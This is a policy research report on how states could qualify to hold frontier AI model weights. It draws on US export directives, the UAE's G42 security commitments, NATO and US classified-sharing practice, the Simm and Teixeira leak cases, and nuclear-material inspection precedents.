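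American export rules no longer have a control written for weights or a published security standard for a foreign holder, but BIS still has general powers. It can restrict exports that support prohibited uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, even when no specific control covers the item. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular product. A company that wanted to send a closed frontier model to a friendly state would therefore have no list of conditions to meet and no assurance that the government would not intervene.

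### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its restricted model Mythos 5 with safeguards added for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not separate users by citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone.

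Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relies on the company's account, which cites only "national security authorities" as the directive's basis.

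On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The 2025 framework controlled copies of weights but allowed foreign customers to send queries, and it exempted the permanent foreign staff of companies from favoured countries. The directive reversed these priorities by cutting off queries and making no exception for staff. It also did not use the framework's country groups. Canada had been in the favoured group, but Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian teams had lost access. A site's security made no difference either, so a British researcher at a perfectly secure site would also have lost access.

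Tech Policy Press reports alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI that the US government can withdraw case by case. The episode strengthens the argument for giving an entrant a full copy of the weights. Remote access ended within hours, but the order would not have stopped a model already running on the entrant's own machines.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

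Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

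A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models the review covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the director of the NSA, rather than a civilian regulator, makes the decision. The test measures how dangerous a model is, so an entrant could not pass it by improving its own security.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how the voluntary system could work. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for the limit. In July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the threat of export controls now makes such requests hard to refuse. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement supports the think tank's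 account of the request.

The administration finalised the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not release it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, while most open-source developers had no preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unresolved whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

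The known facts therefore give little information about transfers to allies. The June directive temporarily barred foreign officials along with all other foreigners. Under the executive order, Washington probably has some influence over whether a foreign agency becomes a trusted partner, and that agency might have to wait until American officials' 30 days are over. Neither the directive nor the public part of the review system provides a way for a state to qualify to hold weights on the basis of its security.

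### Published tests and official discretion

When a test is published, a state can estimate the cost, hire an assessor, find its weaknesses and try again if it fails. Such preparation does not help if the rules depend on its citizens' nationality, or if officials keep the criteria secret or choose new ones for each case.

Discretion over admission also makes security a worse investment. Suppose an entrant can build a compliant site for $1 billion and has a 90% chance of passing the test. If passing guarantees access, the investment breaks even when access is worth about $1.1 billion. If the founding member admits only 30% of the states that pass, access has to be worth about $3.7 billion. Many states would sensibly decide not to build, and the founding member might mistake their caution for inability.

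The government has reason to keep some discretion, because new dangers can appear faster than officials can write rules. The 2025 framework gave companies four months to comply with most of its provisions and a year to meet the main security conditions, but a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards may require action the same day. American export law requires rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also flexible enough to adapt.

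The government also wants to judge whether a country can be trusted, which a security test does not measure. The Commerce Department's stated aim after May 2025 was to share AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Secret intelligence creates another difficulty, though the government has not publicly raised it in this context. If American spies learned that a foreign service had recruited someone at an accredited site, Washington would want to stop the transfer without explaining how it knew.

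These reasons justify a power to refuse or suspend more than they justify secret criteria. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and says the June action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to make the power temporary and subject to disclosure and court review. A joint project could likewise publish its security test and let founding members suspend an entrant's remote access or encrypted hosting for a limited time, with a vote to extend the suspension.

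## The United Arab Emirates' security commitments for American AI

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) recently changed its security practices to get American AI chips and models, which the US government feared would leak to China. From 2023, Emirati companies removed Chinese equipment, accepted conditions on their data centres and let American firms operate some of the centres. Most of the conditions were attached to chip supplies, but they also affect how well a model's weights are protected once they are in the country.

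### From Huawei to Microsoft

Most of the UAE's security commitments come from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on G42's links with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Within weeks, according to Fortune (2023), G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company "cannot work with both sides."

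In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments, though neither government is a party to it. Reuters' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) reported that no direct agreement between the two states governed the transfer of sensitive technology.

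Under the deal, G42 must check who its customers are and stop Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train models. Microsoft can fine G42 and enforce the fines through arbitration in London, so it doesn't depend on Emirati courts and could seize assets in other countries. Smith told Reuters that a second phase might include exporting model weights, but he gave no firm date. Weights could not yet be encrypted while in use, and he thought a solution was at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate, restricted area for the chips and weights. This resembles the separate installation that RAND prescribes at SL4.

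A group of American researchers visited the UAE in late 2024 and described the trip in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. The Emirati government paid travel costs for some of them, but not for the research or writing. G42 told the visitors that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, more than Microsoft had invested, though much of the equipment had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines.

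In September 2024, the United States approved a licence to export chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under an American arms embargo and anyone working for an organisation based in China. It also could not let people from embargoed countries use the site to train models.

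### What G42 promised

The fullest public descriptions of G42's measures come from documents it showed the CSIS group and from Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

| Subject | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and networks | Locked-down sites; computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems | Semafor |
| Staff | Screening of workers and visitors; no Chinese nationals employed at the data centres | Semafor |
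| Supply chain | Removal of Chinese hardware; new sites built only with Western equipment | CSIS, Semafor |
| Customers | Identity checks, with particular attention to customers that train frontier models | CSIS |
| Reporting | Record-keeping, and notice to the American export bureau (BIS) of any breach of a licence | CSIS |
| Use | No surveillance with Microsoft's services or chips; Microsoft's permission needed to share the technology with other governments or armed forces | Press reports cited by CSIS |

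G42 also says it voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on. The number of controls alone is a poor measure of security, because controls range from written policies to guarded doors. The visitors toured a 21-megawatt data centre and found its measures consistent with normal American commercial practice, but they could not fully verify G42's claims. They warned that such measures mainly address privacy and ordinary cybercrime, and may not stop an attack by a state.

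The published staff rules focus on nationality. Barring Chinese citizens makes it harder to place a Chinese national on the staff, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit someone with another passport. Thorough vetting would be difficult in a country that depends heavily on migrant workers. Microsoft has nearly 1,000 staff in the UAE, from 40 nationalities (Microsoft, 2025), so vetting them all thoroughly could require records from dozens of governments.

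### Stargate UAE and OpenAI's conditions

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. A week later, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus. G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), published on the website of the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed.

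OpenAI set out its terms for such projects in a 2025 statement, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*. The company promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and said nobody would get access without its direct approval. If OpenAI enforces this rule in Abu Dhabi, G42 cannot decide alone which technicians work near the weights. The statement also mentions hardware-backed security, cryptographic safeguards and defences against insiders, but gives no specifications that an outsider could test.

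OpenAI also reserved the right to withhold models. It said some advanced models may carry risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and that it would assess the risk before each deployment. A partner country could therefore build a compliant site, receive one model and be refused the next. This is sensible if the next model is more dangerous, but OpenAI did not say which environments it would rule out or what a partner could do to qualify.

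### Whether frontier weights are in the country

The best evidence on whether the weights of advanced closed models are already in the UAE comes from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it was using its chips there to provide access to advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. If those chips run the models, the weights are in the UAE. Microsoft did not name the models, and some requests may go to servers elsewhere. The weights of at least some advanced closed models are probably in the country, but it is unclear whether they include the most capable ones.

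It is also not public whether those weights are encrypted while in use. The encryption that G42 described to the CSIS group keeps customers' data unreadable to foreign governments, even if an American court orders Microsoft to hand it over. G42 did not describe an equivalent measure to hide a model's weights from the Emirati state.

Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, builds the sites where these models would run, and Microsoft operates those sites. There is no public evidence that G42 or the Emirati government has its own readable copy of a closed frontier model. Emirati customers have remote access, but at least some of the machines that process their requests are probably in the Emirates. The American company can still refuse a customer or withdraw a model, as long as the host state lets the company's staff control the machines.

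Stargate UAE probably held no model weights as of mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site as under construction with no working chips, and projected the first 200 megawatts for December. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI thinks G42, an Emirati company, will probably own the chips, while OpenAI and Oracle would run them.

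### Who inspects and who can end access

The CSIS group cites a 2024 report that US Defense Department contractors audit the Microsoft-operated data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. G42's list of licence requirements also included inspections. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 itself, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS would monitor compliance.

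G42 said it would govern the new chips through its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework it described as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, asked BIS to clarify the security and reporting requirements. It also noted that BIS had laid off staff and lost $20 million from its budget in 2025, which raises doubts about how closely the agency could monitor sites abroad.

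Microsoft says it has built a strong compliance system based on industry auditing standards, but neither company nor the Commerce Department appears to have published an audit result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often inspectors visited, whether they tested the defences by attacking them, or what they found. Nor can other states learn from the Emirati case which measures passed and which failed.

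In principle, Microsoft could cut off access by withdrawing its services, and OpenAI could do so by declining to install a model. Washington could also refuse chip licences, but it stopped requiring them for the UAE in July 2026 and would first have to restore that requirement. The companies have financial reasons to hesitate, and a company that needs Emirati money is not an ideal judge of whether an Emirati site is secure enough. Fining G42 would reduce the value of Microsoft's own stake in it. OpenAI signed several more agreements in Abu Dhabi in late 2026, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

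### China and the host state

Critics in Congress argued from the start that the arrangement could benefit China. The House Select Committee on China's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) said the deal could help America but might open a backdoor for American technology to reach China. The committee wanted an official intelligence assessment before the government let the deal proceed. When the larger projects followed in 2025, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called for "verifiable guardrails", as The Cipher Brief reports.

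G42's withdrawal from China also looks less complete when companies linked to it are included. It sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The CSIS group considered this closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. The Emirati state-owned telecoms firm e& owned 40% of Khazna in 2021, and agreed in 2024 to work with Huawei on networks and infrastructure, including data centres. An assessor who checked only G42 would have missed both connections.

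A more serious allegation is that G42 technology reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. American intelligence learned of this in 2022, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of China, describes the report as unconfirmed. If the report is true, the transfer came before G42's pledge of December 2023 and so did not break it, but it would show that G42's leaders had been willing to share sensitive technology before their access to American technology depended on restraint.

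The published promises offer less protection against the Emirati state itself. Sheikh Tahnoun leads both G42, the company that promises to guard the technology, and much of the government's security work. According to CSIS, the Emirati government used a state-controlled firm, DarkMatter, to spy on journalists and activists, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. G42 therefore probably has staff who know how to break into computers, which could help it defend a data centre or take a model from one. Microsoft's ban on surveillance limits how G42 may use the service, but it would not physically stop the host from seizing the machines.

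In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended the Microsoft deal as a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reports. Microsoft executives told the CSIS group that Chinese firms would otherwise have taken the business. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dismissed concerns about the new campus, saying that any advanced data centre there would have to work with operators approved by the American government, according to The National (2025). That requirement partly addresses the concerns, because an American operator can screen users and watch for theft. But the operator still has to rely on Emirati police if someone attacks the building, and it cannot overrule them if they try to seize the weights.

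A spokesperson for the Emirati company G42 told Semafor that its systems gave "verifiable assurance" against diversion. Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they accepted the reasons for American export controls and that they had to separate their AI sector from China, but would keep their wider trade with it. The officials said they had chosen American technology because they thought it was the best, so they might reconsider the separation if Chinese technology caught up.

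### Promotion without new security terms

The UAE gained more from a July 2026 Commerce Department rule than from all its earlier deals with Washington. The rule moved it from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which face tighter export controls, to A:5, the group of close American allies. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), G42 can now buy advanced chips and host frontier models without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. The US government had used conditions on chip licences to regulate the data centres where models run, and those conditions lapsed once G42 no longer needed the licences.

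The article, which strongly criticises the change, says that it also removed licence limits on using Emirati data centres remotely from China. The American chip rule of November 2026, which covers data centres that serve Chinese companies, appears to restore part of that control. Microsoft's agreement with G42 is a separate contract and presumably still applies. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's policy on access to its models also still applies.

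G42's list of measures hardly covers the new threat of military attack. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials now expect to spread most of the campus across several sites, with air defences and some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from one missile, but it would also make theft easier if each site held the weights.

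The case is good evidence that a state will make expensive changes to get AI. G42 gave up equipment and suppliers before it had a licence for its own advanced chips under the 2025 deals, and its executives complained that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors. Progress also depended on clear requirements. One Emirati official told the CSIS group that the government hesitated to separate further from China until Washington explained what would earn a better country classification. This counts against the Carnegie Endowment's advice to keep the path to a better classification vague.

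There is much less evidence that the UAE was promoted because of its security. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, though Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. Just Security suggests that Washington wanted to revive stalled investments and reward the UAE's support in the war with Iran, and notes that the Trump family has financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoun. If a joint project promoted an entrant for similar reasons, the other members could learn little from its accreditation about the safety of the weights. Washington can move the UAE back to a lower group if relations worsen, but by then it might be too late to recover a model that Emirati agencies had copied.

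## How NATO and the United States check allies that receive secrets

Governments that share military secrets already require the recipient to show that it can protect them, and a joint project would place a similar condition on entrants. NATO and the United States both check a state's laws, staff and buildings, and both send inspectors back later. Estonia, which passed, had a Russian spy in charge of protecting NATO's secrets.

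### How a state qualifies

A state that wants classified information from either of them takes roughly the same five steps, though the order varies:

1. It signs a security agreement. It promises to protect the information as well as the sender does, use it only for the agreed purpose, pass it to nobody else without consent, report any loss and admit visiting security experts.
2. It sets up a national security authority, an office responsible for foreign secrets throughout the country.
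3. It vets its people. Under NATO's security policy, anyone who handles documents marked Confidential or higher needs a clearance from their own government. They also need a "need to know", a reason arising from their job to see that particular document.
4. It approves the buildings, companies and computer systems that will hold the information. Each system needs accreditation before it handles NATO secrets.
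5. It receives inspectors. The NATO Office of Security visits members periodically, and American teams survey the states that receive American secrets.

The recipient state does most of the checking itself. For example, Estonia, not NATO, vets Estonian officials. The inspectors mainly judge whether the national authority does its job, so the system depends heavily on the few people who run that authority.

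### The American disclosure policy

The National Disclosure Policy sets the American rules for sharing classified military information. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from a Pentagon training university, explains that a classified annex sets the highest classification each country may receive in each category of information. For example, a country might be eligible for secrets about operating an aircraft but not about manufacturing it.

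Eligibility does not entitle a country to anything. An official decides each release separately, and must find that it meets five criteria:

- It fits American foreign policy and security aims.
- A leak would not create an unreasonable risk to America's military position.
- The recipient will protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States.
- The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
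- The release contains only what its purpose requires.

Good security is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and Washington can refuse a state with excellent vaults because it expects too little in return.

The protection criterion compares the recipient's security with the sender's. A joint project that copied it would ask an entrant to match the founding members' security, whether or not that reached SL5. This would answer the complaint that founding members demand more than they achieve. It would also let them share more copies of the weights while their own defences were too weak to stop a major power.

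American officials must also avoid raising false hopes. They may not give a foreign government any information about a particular weapon, even its price, until they have authority to release the most highly classified information the sale would require. In a joint project, the same rule would keep an entrant from building a shielded site for a model that the founding members had not agreed to share.

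DSCU counts about 72 countries with general security agreements. The agreements are reciprocal, so the other governments may send their own teams to the United States. This is a useful precedent for a project in which joining states want to inspect the founding members.

### What the surveys cover

A committee from the State Department, the Pentagon and the armed services administers the policy and surveys foreign governments. Its teams review personnel, information, industrial and physical security. They also ask the local American embassy for its views.

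*Defense Trade* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the surveys as reviews of a government's security laws, regulations and procedures. The team checks that the government has procedures for clearing staff, keeps uncleared people away from the secrets and promptly reports suspected leaks. A good result can lead to a security agreement or raise the country's eligibility, while a bad one can lower it. Because the annex is classified, other states cannot learn from the results.

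A survey team talks mostly to the officials whose work it judges. It can read the vetting rules but cannot tell whether a particular official is loyal, and it sees the country only during the visit. It also needs the host's consent, and GAO found that some surveys were late partly because foreign governments had not cooperated.

For the threat from spies, the committee can use CIA risk assessments, which evaluate a country's security forces and the risks of releasing secrets to it. The committee aimed to survey each country every five years and wanted a new CIA assessment every two. GAO checked how many were less than five years old:

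| | Less than five years old | Five years or older | Never done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security surveys | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| CIA risk assessments | 22% | 66% | 12% |

These figures cover the countries for which the committee approved exceptions to the policy for advanced weapons between 1997 and 2002. One employee, who also had other duties, scheduled all the surveys. The figures are more than 20 years old and the situation may have improved since, but they show that even a rich government legally required to check its partners can neglect the visits.

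The committee's secretariat told GAO that members had sometimes granted an exception allowing a transfer without a survey because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. About 70% of the countries under the policy received at least one exception for advanced weapons in those six years. FAS's *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* notes that the United States sometimes shares secrets even with states that are not allies.

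In one case, an intelligence agency discovered that a country requesting an advanced weapon could not protect classified information, but did not tell the committee during its review. A joint project would face the same problem with several governments' intelligence agencies, each reluctant to reveal what it knew.

### Herman Simm

The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* describes Herman Simm, the spy who ran Estonia's national security authority. Simm was a police officer in Soviet Estonia and a KGB informant from 1985. After independence he headed the national police, but lost that post in May 1995 and left the force that summer with a grievance. A former KGB officer living in Estonia as a businessman then recruited him for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

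Simm joined the Defence Ministry in August 1995 and received access to top-secret material in November. He took charge of the ministry's department for protecting state secrets in 2001. Estonia joined NATO in March 2004, and from June 2004 to November 2006 Simm headed the national security authority. He controlled the exchange of secrets with NATO and the European Union, and he issued the certificates that allowed Estonian officials to see them.

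Investigators found that he had collected at least 24 documents containing Estonian state secrets and 362, about 15 times as many, containing the secrets of other states and international organisations. He also collected at least 2,908 internal documents that were not state secrets.

NATO's own assessment was harsher. A classified 141-page report concluded that the spy had passed on thousands of classified documents, according to *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy "Most Damaging in Alliance History"* (Atlantic Council, 2010), which summarises a Der Spiegel article. Some of the documents described NATO's encryption systems. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) reports that the head of the Estonian Security Police called the damage "fragmentary" and said no system would need rebuilding from scratch. The police chief had reason to play down the damage, and the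 prosecutors' lower count may reflect only what they could prove.

### How Simm was found, and what the inspections had missed

Simm's second handler, Sergei Yakovlev, was an SVR officer who posed as a Portuguese businessman. Another ally, Lithuania, found Simm when its security service investigated Yakovlev and traced his contacts, according to 15min's *Information collected by Lithuania's SSD helped Estonians catch a spy*. The Estonian police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008, eight weeks after Simm had left the ministry, and arrested him on 19 September, after he had spied for 13 years.

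Before Estonia joined NATO, experts checked its system for protecting secrets and found that it met the alliance's requirements. They may have been right. Simm helped to run the system, and the Estonian Security Police describe him as careful, punctual and demanding at work, so an inspector looking for unlocked safes or missing signatures would have found little to criticise.

The personal checks also missed Simm. Estonian law gave the police ten days to vet him in 1995, and they found nothing against him then or in later checks. The KGB had left lists of its officers or agents in Latvia and Lithuania, but not in Estonia. The authorities also failed to ask how an official could afford frequent holidays, expensive paintings and about half a dozen properties, a lapse of the kind Lobjakas thinks other NATO governments would notice. Allied professionals trusted Simm too. Britain invited him to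 a security course at a defence intelligence base, according to Eesti Elu's *Herman Simm, story of a Russian deep cover mole III*.

More frequent visits might not have helped. Had inspectors come once every five years, the American target, they would have had only about an even chance of visiting during Simm's two and a half years as head of the authority. If they had come then, he would probably have received them himself.

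A joint project could reduce this risk by dividing responsibilities. The person who approves access to the weights should not also control the site or keep its records, and at least one other member's vetting service could check the few people in the most powerful posts. A host state might refuse to let foreigners investigate its senior security officials, but the founding members would then know how much they would have to take on trust.

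After the arrest, NATO sent intelligence teams to Tallinn to assess the damage, and two Russian diplomats lost their accreditation to its headquarters, according to Associated Press (2019). In February 2009, a court sentenced Simm to twelve and a half years in prison. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, so allies that lose confidence in a member usually have to respond by sharing less with it. Lobjakas expected the case to reinforce older members' suspicions that newer ones could not be fully trusted.

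### A leak from inside the leading member

The United States, which has far more experience guarding secrets, suffered a large leak of its own in 2022 and 2023. Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, posted secrets to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years.

Teixeira received a top-secret clearance in June 2021. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) dates his first posts to February 2022 and his arrest to 13 April 2023. At first he retyped passages from documents. From about January 2023 he took documents home, photographed them and posted the pictures, including some that showed troop positions in a current war.

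Colleagues had caught him at least four times. In mid-2022 one saw him reading intelligence that he did not need for his work. In September another saw him copying some onto a note, and his superiors told him to shred it, but nobody checked whether he did. In October he revealed suspiciously detailed knowledge at a briefing and was ordered to stop. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. Three people knew they had a duty to report such behaviour but deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. Some members of the unit feared those officials would "overreact".

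His job was to keep the computers running, not to read what was on them. Many people in the unit assumed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on the network. At night, three-person crews had the building to themselves, and nobody monitored what they printed. His background check had turned up some negative information, but the vetting agency did not share it with his unit.

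The unit's internal checks were weak, and a formal pass from outside inspectors can hide problems. After the leak, Air Force inspectors rated the unit's programme for overseeing its intelligence work compliant, even though many members had not completed the required training and supervisors did not help get violations reported.

The consequences inside the unit were severe. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023). It also removed the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Allies have much less power to respond to such a leak than Washington, which would probably reconsider what it shares with an ally that lost American secrets, because most of them need American intelligence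 more than the United States needs theirs.

### Are newcomers weaker holders?

Simm went undetected for much longer than Teixeira, but this does not show that newcomers are weaker, because Simm concealed his spying and Teixeira published what he took. A fairer comparison is with Americans who also spied in secret. Aldrich Ames worked in counter-intelligence at the CIA and sold secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen did the same at the FBI, with interruptions, for about 22 years until 2001. Like Simm, both were responsible for protecting secrets.

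Conviction figures do not settle the question either. In the decade to 2018, Estonia jailed four people for treason and about a dozen for spying, according to The Moscow Times (2018). These numbers are high for a country of 1.3 million people, but Estonia faces intense Russian espionage and makes its cases public. A state with no convictions may have failed to catch anyone, so a joint project that counted convictions against an entrant would reward states that don't look for spies.

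The cases suggest that large and small states fail in different ways. A small state has few specialists, so one traitor can control nearly everything its allies send. In a state that has recently changed regime, experienced officials may also have old ties to a hostile intelligence service. A large state gives so many people access that a junior technician can reach secrets his job doesn't require. To guard weights, a small entrant would therefore need to divide authority among more people, while a large founding member would need to give fewer people access.

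### Sharing documents piece by piece

Allies limit the damage from any one traitor by dividing their secrets. Compartments are groups of related secrets, each with its own list of authorised people, so a general clearance is not enough to see them. The need-to-know rule then limits each person to what their work requires. The state that produced a document also controls who else may receive it.

Dividing secrets probably limited the damage in the Simm case. According to Lobjakas, the United States, Britain, France and Germany filter the intelligence they give to NATO and share their most valuable material with only a few trusted partners. Simm could see most of what NATO sent to Estonia, but not what those countries had withheld from NATO.

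Suppose a government has 10,000 equally valuable secrets and gives a different 500 to each of ten partners. If each partner has an independent 10% chance of losing its share in a year, the government will lose 500 secrets a year on average, or 5% of the total. It would almost never lose all 5,000 shared secrets, and it would still have the 5,000 it didn't share. If it instead gave all ten partners the same model weights, with the same risk for each partner, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them lost the whole model within a year.

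After a document leaks, governments can also repair some of the damage by changing codes, rewriting war plans or moving troops, but they cannot change what a stolen model can do.

### Why weights are hard to divide

One set of weights carries all of a model's abilities. A founding member can remove the chapter on nerve agents from a manual before sharing it, but a model's knowledge of chemistry is spread across many weights that it also uses for other tasks. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can reverse that training. An entrant that has to run the model needs the whole file, so splitting it into parts would not limit what the entrant receives.

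Need-to-know works better for model weights than for documents. An analyst has to read a report to use it and can then remember or photograph it, but people can use a model without seeing its weights, and nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. The restricted software that RAND recommends at SL3 applies need-to-know to researchers, and confidential computing is meant to extend it to the technicians who maintain the machines, the role Teixeira had. These measures reduce the number of people who could steal the model, but a successful thief would get just as much.

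Arms exporters have a similar problem, because an aircraft is also hard to share in pieces. GAO lists several safeguards the United States uses when it sells advanced weapons, and most have a rough equivalent for AI models.

| Safeguard for weapons | Equivalent for a model | Main weakness for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Export version with lower capability | A smaller or less capable model | The entrant may not think it worth the cost of joining |
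| Delay until American forces have something better | The previous generation of model | An older model can still be dangerous |
| Features that prevent reverse engineering | Encrypted hosting | The host has unlimited time with the chips |
| Withheld software source code | Withheld training methods and data | The entrant can still run and retrain the model |
| Power to stop supplying spare parts | Power to withhold updates and later models | The copy works without them |

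GAO also found weaknesses in the original measures. A former ally that is denied spare parts can take them from its other aircraft or buy them on the grey market. Delaying an export until the United States has a better weapon fails if that weapon arrives late. The Air Force had planned to field the F/A-22 fighter in 1995, but by 2003 it expected to do so in December 2005. If a contract had promised a foreign buyer an older aircraft in 1995, the buyer would have received it ten years before the United States had the F/A-22.

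A joint project could tie the release to an event instead of a date, giving an entrant an older model only after the founding members had a better one in service and had tested how dangerous the older one would be if stolen. This would limit the loss of technological advantage, and inspectors could see how the entrant guarded a real model before it received a stronger one. However, a clean record with the older model would be weak evidence, because a foreign intelligence service might keep its agent inactive until the stronger one arrived.

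Remote access is most like sharing documents piece by piece, because the entrant receives only individual answers from the model. A spy in Simm's position could copy the answers that reached his country, perhaps for distillation, but he could not take the model itself. If the entrant held a full copy of the weights, he could arrange its theft.

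## Inspections of how states guard nuclear material

American law requires states that import American nuclear material to guarantee its security. Unlike states that exchange military secrets, which promise to admit each other's inspectors, these importers usually do not promise to admit American inspectors. American teams have still visited some of their sites since 1974. These visits are the closest precedent for a joint project that would make security a condition of receiving something dangerous.

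### What the recipient promises

The United States exports uranium, reactors and major reactor parts under nuclear cooperation agreements, which often last 30 years or more. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), 27 were in force that year, and the Atomic Energy Act requires nine provisions in each. Four of them resemble conditions that a joint project might set:

- The recipient guarantees adequate physical security for the material and for anything it makes from it.
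- It needs American consent before it passes the material to anyone else.
- It stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), the materials a bomb-maker could use, only at sites the United States has approved.
- If it has no nuclear weapons, the United States can demand the material back should it explode a nuclear device or end its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material peacefully.

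A state that left a reactor unguarded would break its security guarantee, but the United States could not use its right to demand the material back, because that right does not cover poor security. Congress added the security requirement in 1978, and three older agreements still lacked it in 2011.

American officials judge security against IAEA guidelines, which call for vaults, fences, sensors, alarms, trained guards and controls on the material itself. The strictest protection applies to Category I, which starts at 2 kilograms of separated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium. A joint project would need both the IAEA's categories, which grade material by how dangerous it is, and RAND's levels, which grade a site's defences.

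None of the 27 agreements gave the United States a specific right to check the guarantee. Most said only that the two sides would review and consult on security, so American teams could visit only the sites the host allowed.

### What the American teams found

A typical team included officials from the Energy and State Departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and, from 1988, the Defense Department. The team discussed the host country's security rules with its government, toured one or more sites, compared the sites with the IAEA guidelines and recommended improvements. GAO examined the records of these visits, compared them with export data, and visited four foreign facilities itself.

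| What GAO checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Visits from 1994 to 2010 | 55 |
| Site met the guidelines | 27 visits (49%) |
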